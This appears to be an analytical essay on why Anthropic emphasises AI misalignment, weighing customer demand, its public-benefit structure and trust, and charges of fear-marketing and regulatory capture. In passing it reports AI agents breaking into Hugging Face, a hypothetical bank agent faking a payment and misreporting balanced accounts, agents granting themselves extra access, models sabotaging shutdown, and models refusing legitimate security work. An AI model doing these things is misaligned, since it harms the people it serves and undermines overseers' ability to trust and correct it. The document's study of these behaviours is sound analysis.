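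OpenAI began 2026 with 60% of its revenue coming from consumers. By August, its sales to businesses had overtaken those to consumers, months earlier than it had forecast, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was just over $10 billion. Anthropic's was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's (2026) report on the amended S-1, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If businesses accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue and a little over half of OpenAI's, Anthropic sold more than twice as much to businesses as OpenAI did.

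These differences match the differences in emphasis fairly well. Google and Meta make their money mainly from advertising, and part of what xAI sells is computing capacity, which a customer can rent without trusting Grok. OpenAI started talking much more about misalignment in 2026, the year businesses became its main source of income, but the Hugging Face break-in explains that change more directly. Google DeepMind doesn't fit the pattern well either, since it published more safety papers than Anthropic while most of Google's revenue came from advertising.

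Anthropic's revenue mix could also be a result of its concern about safety. Amodei told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He thought selling to businesses gave Anthropic better incentives. If he chose his customers partly for that reason, the revenue mix and the emphasis would go together even if no customer had ever asked about misalignment. But the danger he described was addictive chatbots, which isn't necessarily a misalignment problem, because a chatbot can be addictive while doing exactly what its developers intended.

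### What buyers ask for

Surveys suggest that businesses care a lot about whether AI works and whether their data is secure. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% were concerned about reliability and hallucination (a model making things up) and 53% about privacy and security. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester said that cost and trust matter to enterprises.

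None of these categories is misalignment. A model that invents a court case is unreliable, whether or not it has learned to pursue the wrong goal, and a manager who wants a trustworthy supplier may mean one that won't raise its prices. A more useful survey would ask buyers to choose between two models with the same error rate, price and data protection, after telling them that the maker of one often warns about losing control of AI. The share who preferred that model, and how much extra they would pay for it, would show whether buyers value the emphasis itself.

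The customers Kahn interviewed mostly talked about what Claude could do. The design software company Figma picked it for a product that turns typed instructions into working apps, because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". IBM valued Claude's ability to work with old programming languages that banks still use. Microsoft found it better than OpenAI's models with spreadsheets and presentations.

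Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, gave a reason closer to safety. Its head of technology partnerships said that clients in finance and health care had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Kahn added that independent safety tests supported the clients' view. Salesforce isn't neutral, since it owns a stake in Anthropic that Sacra estimates is worth about $5 billion. "Secure" probably meant that Claude was harder to trick into revealing secrets or breaking its rules, which mainly protects a company from misuse.

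Coding seems to have brought in more customers than anything else. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst describes Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, as the biggest driver of its growth. A November 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on AI models and held 54% of the coding market, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI has disputed Menlo's earlier figures. But if the survey is roughly right, Anthropic's share outside coding must have been below 40%. A reputation for caution should help at least as much in medicine or banking as in programming, so Anthropic's lead in coding is more likely to come from Claude's skill at it.

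Price matters too, and at the end of 2025 Anthropic's rivals sold considerably cheaper models. Still, Kahn wrote that most enterprises would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. By the following summer, enterprises were watching their bills more closely. An AI consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that its business customers had started to focus on "cost per unit of intelligence", and OpenAI cut its prices.

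Sacra reports that many companies buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them whenever a new release changes which model is better for a task. A company's reputation on misalignment doesn't change that quickly. Anthropic's existing customers also spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. After a year of using Claude, those customers could judge it by its work and had less need to rely on what Anthropic said about safety.

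In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself described their behavior as misaligned. OpenAI's revenue from businesses still doubled between the second and third quarters, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Mills had reported similar growth in September, although her sources put OpenAI's annualized total revenue at nearly $70 billion and the later figure was about $50 billion. If businesses chose suppliers by their record on misalignment, some should have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's total revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

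OpenAI's new products may have hidden the effect of the break-in. Its business sales grew rapidly after it launched the model GPT-5.6 Sol and the product ChatGPT Work, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026). They might have grown even faster without the break-in, and large companies can take months to change suppliers. OpenAI's frankness afterward may also have reassured some customers. But OpenAI evidently gained more sales from better products than it lost from any reaction to the break-in. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth to a period of weaker model quality, strong competition from OpenAI, and problems with how its Fable model retained customers' data. He also mentioned claims that demand had fallen for seasonal reasons.

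### Would a bank care about misalignment?

Suppose a bank uses an agent to check that its accounts balance. The agent could make an ordinary error, such as misreading a number. It could follow instructions that a thief had hidden in an email and send him customer records, which would be a security failure caused by misuse. Or it could find a $4,000 gap it can't explain, invent a payment to fill it, and report that everything balances.

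The invented payment is a case of misalignment, and it may be the failure the bank would most want to avoid. Staff can look for misread numbers by comparing totals, but that check would miss the invented payment because the agent has made the totals match. The bank would also want to know about agents that exceed their instructions, for example by giving themselves access to more accounts to finish a job. Research on whether models can tell when they are being tested is also relevant, because banks usually try software before buying it, and a trial would be misleading if the model behaved better during it than afterward.

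Other findings about misalignment would interest the bank much less. It does no AI safety research, so it has no particular reason to care whether a model would do that work poorly. It also learns little about this year's accounts from an argument that a much more capable system might one day escape human control.

Most of the harm from such an escape would fall on people other than the bank. Switching from a rival's model to Claude may protect the bank from a dishonest agent, but a catastrophe caused by another company's model would hurt it just as much. Its purchase would also make almost no difference to which AI company leads the industry. A bank looking after its own interests would therefore pay for an honest agent but would pay very little to reduce the risk of extinction, even if it took that risk seriously. Some executives may want to support a careful company on principle, but they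 have to justify the expense to people who want the model for accounting work.

Warnings about extinction could still help sell Claude indirectly. A bank can't inspect a model's training, so it may judge the maker by how careful it seems. Someone hiring a builder might reasonably prefer one who worries about earthquakes, even where they never happen, because that builder will probably wire the house carefully too. Similarly, a bank might expect a company worried about losing control of superhuman AI to take care to stop an agent from inventing payments.

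This works best when buyers have little else to go on. A bank that has used several models for a year has its own record of their mistakes and can consult independent tests. A company that worries about misalignment might even be worse at the ordinary parts of the job. Kahn reported that in 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run the vending machines in Anthropic's office. The model told people to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it gave all Anthropic staff a 25% discount even though almost everyone in the building worked for Anthropic. These mistakes showed incompetence more than misalignment, but they would still have lost a shopkeeper money.

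Kate Jensen, who used to run sales at Anthropic and now heads its business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to work. "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?" she said. An aligned model should pass that test, but so should any good software. Every AI company with business customers has a reason to promise reliability, so customers' demand for it doesn't explain why Anthropic alone would also warn that AI might escape human control.

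The two concerns are getting closer as businesses give agents more to do. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst said that investors should think of rogue AI less as science fiction and more as an operational risk that grows with an agent's access to real systems. A company whose agent misbehaves could face lawsuits or higher security costs, and the agent's supplier could lose the trust of other customers. An agent can do little damage by lying about a payment that somebody still has to approve, but its honesty matters as much as its accuracy once it can send the money itself.

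So customers have a better reason to ask about misalignment now than they did in 2023, and they have the same reason to ask OpenAI and Google. If customers are an important cause of Anthropic's emphasis, the companies that sell agents to businesses should become more alike in how much they emphasize misalignment. OpenAI's misalignment reports and Google's account of its training mistake fit that prediction, though the accidents of 2026 gave both companies other reasons to publish.

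### The customers came later

Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic's founders at first had no idea how the company would make money, so they didn't have a business plan built around cautious companies. By inter.capital's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $87 million in January 2024, well after it had published *Core Views on AI Safety*. Annualized revenue reached $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Sacra estimates that it was $80 billion by October 2026.

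Before founding Anthropic, Amodei seems to have expected customers to make safety harder. At OpenAI, he grew concerned that rapid scaling combined with market incentives could undermine safety, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. In his memo from that period, he also described an ideal of 75% public good and 25% market, which kept selling products secondary. He might have guessed that safety would sell, but the "synergies" he described in 2025 sound more like a welcome surprise.

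Customers could still be helping to sustain the emphasis. Once a company has told thousands of buyers that it is more careful than its competitors, talking less about safety might worry them, and its sales staff would lose a familiar argument. Jensen's team can find that argument useful without holding any view about extinction.

If sales were shaping what Anthropic says, the company should increasingly talk about the kinds of safety that customers pay for. There are some signs of this. The S-1 treats alignment as an ordinary problem, and Mowshowitz thought the filing also understated how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Anthropic's 2026 Super Bowl advertising promised to keep ads out of Claude, as Sacra notes, and did not discuss misalignment. That campaign was aimed at the public, but a promise not to show ads is easier to check than a promise to control superhuman AI.

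Other statements are hard to explain as salesmanship. Amodei's and Hubinger's replies to Coxon's resignation came only weeks before the public offering, and a sales department is unlikely to have wanted either. A buyer who hears that a company has no plan for controlling its future models could easily decide to wait or to buy from a more optimistic competitor.

### Warnings can put buyers off

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) points out that airlines learned long ago to keep safety out of their advertising. She cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with the custom in the 1980s and advertised its security during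 a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

Gioino argues that Amodei is making a similar mistake, because calling Anthropic the safe AI company implies that AI is unsafe. She points to polls showing that Americans distrust the technology, including one by Quinnipiac in which more than three-quarters of people said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei has blamed this distrust on the industry's failure to deliver promised benefits, such as cures for diseases, and denied that executives' warnings caused it. The polls can't settle this, because they don't show what people would think if he had kept quiet.

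They also cover the general public, whereas most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Those businesses are like an airline buying a new jet, which will ask the manufacturer about crashes in detail even though its passengers don't want to think about them. Gioino herself notes that Anthropic's focus on safety has reassured corporate buyers. Still, those buyers have their own customers and employees, who may be less willing to use a product whose maker keeps calling the technology dangerous.

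Safeguards can reduce sales more directly than warnings do. Customers complain when a model refuses legitimate work, such as writing attack code for a security team testing its own network. To deal with this, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is available only through restricted programs for cybersecurity and biology. The Pentagon has also clashed with the company over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

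Enforcing its rules could also reduce Anthropic's income, because being stricter can drive away paying customers as well as attract them. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to $1.7–2.3 billion. The problem with these customers is mostly misuse or breach of contract, so the figure is weak evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would give up to prevent misalignment.

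Release delays are the commercial drawback most relevant to misalignment, because a company that finds a model deceiving its testers may have to hold the model back. Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that delaying a release can make it lose ground to competitors. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Anthropic's leaders evidently don't expect customers to stay loyal to the most cautious company if another one has a much better model.

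## Does the public-benefit structure produce the emphasis?

A company loses sales when it holds back a misbehaving model, and its shareholders may object. Anthropic's shareholders can do little about such a decision, because the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), trustees with no financial stake elect most of its board, and its founders can outvote everyone else on most other matters. This protection from investors leaves Anthropic's leaders free to take misalignment seriously, and the structure may even oblige them to.

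### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to weigh the stockholders' interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. In its first certificate, from 2021, Anthropic promised to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found, in copies that someone else had obtained from the state, that later versions replaced this phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity".

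Neither version mentions misalignment. Studying deceptive models would fit the wording about developing AI "responsibly," but so would concentrating on biased answers or cyberattacks.

The duty to balance is also loose. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Suppose a new model sometimes deceives its testers. Anthropic's board could delay the release for six months and give up billions of dollars, or release the model with extra monitoring because it might speed up medical research. A court would probably accept either decision.

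Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Going public lowered Anthropic's threshold from about $19 billion in stock, at its May 2026 valuation, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. But stockholders can sue on the same terms whether they think the company is reckless or too cautious.

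Directors of ordinary corporations also have a good deal of freedom, and can usually defend a delay by arguing that an accident would cost the company more in the long run. The PBC form matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In an Associated Press analysis, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis cited Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. A PBC's board could have weighed that worry against the price.

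The Associated Press reported that experts thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and offer little guidance.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* measures the company against five goals. The first is solving the technical problems of AI safety, which would include misalignment. The others concern safety laws, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. Being a PBC therefore gives Anthropic a regular occasion to write about misalignment. But Anthropic chose the goals and their order, and another PBC could put curing diseases first. The report's own foreword, by Daniela Amodei, begins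 with Claude's contributions to drug design and to fighting an Ebola outbreak.

### Who holds the votes

The S-1 that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
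| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, or LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Stockholders decide most matters through the general vote, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' single Class F share decides that vote by itself. Without that share, the founders would have little formal power, because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei owns only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

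Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic can't dilute the Class F share by issuing more stock. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to use the share's votes, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

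The largest outside investors have no general vote. When Anthropic went public, it also sold $26.0 billion of Class N stock to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Anthropic, 2026). Google therefore can't use its shares to make Anthropic talk less about risk. Suppliers have contractual rights over financing and computing power, but there is no evidence that any has used those rights to pressure the company.

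The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects four. Anthropic amended the S-1 before the offering, but the final prospectus kept this division of power, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The trust has less control over one of its four seats than over the others. According to 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and let employees vote instead. The founders' three directors and one whom the employees preferred would hold four seats, a majority of the board. That may be what Mowshowitz meant when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Whether they can would depend partly on who sits on the committee, since members loyal to the trust would have little reason to reject its choice.

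When Anthropic filed the S-1, the trust's appointees were not a majority of the sitting directors. One had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, which left three trust appointees and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the offering. Amodei could therefore have prevailed even if the trust's directors had all voted against him.

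### What the trust can do

Anthropic stated in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model.

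An important exception applies when Anthropic justifies proceeding with a risky model by arguing that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If the decision relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. A company in a race is especially likely to argue this way, so the trust has a veto where it may need one most, although the veto comes from a policy that Anthropic wrote for itself.

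Critics have long suspected that the trust is weak. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders couldn't check, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret. loops found no clause in the certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders override the trust, and guessed that the agreement contained one. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* still called the trust opaque, but said the trust could stop company decisions. Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 four days later.

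That answered the complaint about secrecy, but the agreement is hard for outside investors to enforce. Sharma reports that they can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that much until the lawsuit ends. At Anthropic's current value, this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but an investor who thought all of them had failed would probably need another legal remedy.

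The founders also helped select the first trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The company's case for the trust depends on the trustees' independence. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that people with no financial interest in the company can balance the public's interests against the stockholders'. Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment.

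The trust's publicly recorded acts so far are appointments. In April 2026, it put Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on the board. Anthropic's announcement highlighted his experience in medicine and his interest in using AI for health care. The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release or changed what the company said about misalignment. It may have changed decisions in private, or executives may have dropped plans they expected it to oppose. But without an example, there is little reason to credit the trust with Anthropic's emphasis on misalignment.

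Anthropic could afford a delay if the trust's directors insisted on one. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. By Zinner's figures, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing, in the year from September 30, or about $17 billion every 90 days. The offering and the private sale left it with about $117 billion after fees, and its existing models would keep earning money during a delay. The greater danger would be falling behind competitors, and the trust can't protect Anthropic from that.

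### Other companies, other forms

OpenAI converted its business to a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which chooses the company's whole board, has more power in some ways than Anthropic's trust. An agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive normally makes the final decision on releases, as Anthropic's does. Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

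But the Foundation's large stake in OpenAI makes it less independent than the trust, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." This could help explain why OpenAI's emphasis on misalignment has been less steady than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's history counts against that explanation. Before the conversion, its nonprofit controlled the business outright and had a legal duty to its mission rather than to investors. Under that stricter arrangement, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and Altman became more optimistic. The company took up misalignment again after the Hugging Face break-in, by which time it had become more like an ordinary business.

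When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Still, the episode suggests that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff would leave with him. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have the same problem.

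Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. It had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Evidently a company can drop the status if its owner no longer wants it. Anthropic would find it harder to change its structure, because several groups would have to agree.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has a public-benefit structure. That fits Meta's low emphasis on misalignment, but DeepMind has published a great deal of safety research. Zuckerberg's voting control protects him from shareholders about as well as the Class F share protects Anthropic's founders, and he has used that freedom to play down the risk. Protection from investors lets leaders say what they think about misalignment without making them worry about it.

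### Which came first?

The dates suggest that concern about misalignment led to the structure. Anthropic's founders had published research on misalignment for years before they chose the public-benefit corporation form in 2021. *Core Views on AI Safety* came out in March 2023, and Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust's shares that May, when it closed a funding round. At first the trust could elect only one of five directors, and that number was due to grow to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The founders' Class F share did not exist until the public offering in November 2026.

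The structure could still preserve an emphasis that it didn't create. It makes it difficult for investors to replace the founders with people who would rather not talk about misalignment, and it lets the board refuse a buyer who would rather not talk about it either. Neither threat seems to have arisen, since investors have been eager to fund Anthropic as it is.

The trust will matter more once the founders leave. Its Class T share never expires, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic after enough of them have gone. The trust is supposed to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of its members in late 2026 was best known for it. The company's stated public benefit also doesn't require the trustees to choose directors who worry about misalignment, so a future chief executive could probably satisfy them while emphasizing curing diseases instead.

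## Is the emphasis a bid for publicity or favorable regulation?

Anthropic's structure leaves its leaders free to say what they think about AI, but critics suspect that commercial interests shape what they say. Some think the company warns of danger to advertise how powerful its models are, since a model that could hack into a bank would have to be very good with computers. Others think Anthropic wants expensive rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford. If audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could now easily afford them, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would have to close. Strict rules can also be hard on companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

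The charge that Anthropic wants publicity and the charge that it wants favorable regulation need separate tests, though people often treat them as one. A company that only wanted attention wouldn't care whether a law passed, while one that wanted a particular law might prefer to work quietly.

### Who makes the charges

Sam Altman has accused Anthropic of using fear for publicity. In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting access to its new model Mythos to a few organizations and warning about how well it could hack. Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people "we have built a bomb, we were about to drop it on your head" and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry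 use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands.

The best-known accusation that Anthropic emphasizes misalignment to win favorable regulation comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar". In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

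Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs, made a similar argument in *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, published in RealClearMarkets. He wrote that auditing and licensing requirements tend to favor companies with a lot of capital, so for Anthropic, strict regulation "seems less a brake than a moat". While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun had accused AI companies of scaring regulators for their own benefit.

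Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had kept telling the public about risks and asking for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

Amodei doesn't deny that a reputation for safety is useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. Those companies then became more interested in the practice, he wrote, and customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect. So Anthropic does seek publicity for being careful, which is different from Altman's accusation that it seeks publicity for being dangerous.

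### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public in April 2026 but released it more widely within weeks. According to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), the White House had shut down the company's flagship models, Mythos and the related model Fable, by mid-June. Anthropic now sells later versions of both.

The first part of this story fits Altman's theory well. A product that its maker considers too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention, and the few customers allowed to have it will probably feel fortunate. But the danger doesn't seem to have been invented. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, who doesn't work for Anthropic, said Mythos's abilities called for urgent international cooperation. Four months after Altman's remark, OpenAI gave a similar warning about its forthcoming model, Astra.

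A warning can be both true and an advertisement, and Altman hadn't claimed that Mythos was weak. If this one was an advertisement, it ended badly. Stan wrote that no company had had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". The shutdown shows that telling a government your product is dangerous carries a risk that most advertising doesn't. It doesn't show what Anthropic intended in April, because a company can seek publicity and have the attempt backfire.

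The Mythos warnings were mainly about cyberattacks, which are a form of misuse. Even if Altman was entirely right about Mythos, his claim would explain why Anthropic talks about misuse, which OpenAI and Google also talk about.

Misalignment is also harder to turn into an advertisement. A security firm choosing between two models might buy one because it can find flaws in any network, but learning that the model lies to its testers would be a reason to buy the other. The publicity theory can explain the emphasis on misalignment only if stories about scheming models make people think of intelligence rather than defects. Some of these stories probably do, because a model that plots against its makers sounds more impressive than one that misreads dates, especially to people who don't plan to buy either.

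### Experiments on misbehaving models

If Anthropic used misalignment research for publicity, it would have a reason to make its models sound more cunning than the experiments show. In *Position*, a 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues examined research that describes models in human terms such as deception, scheming and self-preservation, and concluded that many of these studies need stronger evidence for their claims.

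One of their examples is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

Two of Gupta and colleagues' own experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. When they graded the same answers under different settings, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so a researcher seeking publicity could more than triple the figure without changing the model. They then trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some apparent emergent misalignment may therefore be an ordinary effect of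 training on unusual data, whether or not the data is harmful.

In a third experiment, they tested probes, which check a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. The probes often flagged deception when a model was only being sarcastic or reciting a deceptive line as an actor would.

The paper criticizes how researchers interpret their results but doesn't dismiss the results. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what effects its behavior has, and why it behaves that way. They think the first kind is enough to justify monitoring a model or disclosing its behavior. But they object that researchers who have shown only what a model did often write as though they knew its intentions.

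This criticism supports the publicity charge less than it might seem to, because Gupta and colleagues don't single out Anthropic, and much of the work they criticize comes from universities and nonprofits that have no model to sell. They also praise two papers that Anthropic researchers helped write. Denison and colleagues (2024) ran more than 10,000 trials to measure rare behavior, and Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests with many different prompts and several versions of the model. Over-interpretation seems to be common across the field, and researchers who want citations have a motive for it wherever they work.

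A company might still exaggerate in its announcements what its researchers say cautiously in their papers. Comparing announcements with papers, for both Anthropic and its rivals, would test whether the emphasis is a bid for publicity more directly than reviewing the papers alone. Hacker-Opus, Anthropic's deliberately misaligned model, would at least be a strange choice for advertising, since it showed that standard tests, which customers rely on when they buy Claude, can miss misalignment.

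### California's two bills

The accusation about regulation is easier to check, because bills specify which companies they cover. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and made their developers liable for some catastrophes. Very few companies spent that much on a model, and Anthropic expected to be one of them. The bill would not have covered most startups, but some built their products on Meta's free models and feared that Meta would stop releasing them.

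Lansing's claim in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 is too strong. In July 2024 the company declined to support the bill as it stood and asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted some of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

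Anthropic had therefore asked for a weaker bill than safety advocates wanted and then given it lukewarm approval. A company that wanted to burden its competitors with costly rules would have asked for the original version. But Anthropic was still more supportive of the bill than its main rivals, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all opposed it. Musk was more supportive than Anthropic, saying that California should probably pass the bill.

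The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which took effect in 2026. Lansing calls the law "far weaker" than SB 1047, and safety advocates had wanted a stronger law. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic was already well past that figure, so the heavier duties applied to it but not to the startups Sacks was worried about.

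Sacks wrote his post about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He could reply that he meant the state laws as a whole, and that fifty different sets of rules would be hard on a small company even if each was mild. That worry is reasonable, but it is about the number of laws, and Anthropic has proposed a federal law to solve that problem.

### The leaked bill

A federal law could preempt, or override, state laws. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that preemption "should be surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. The framework's duties fell on frontier developers, and auditors would have been rated and assigned so that companies couldn't shop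 for a lenient one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before the government could block the model.

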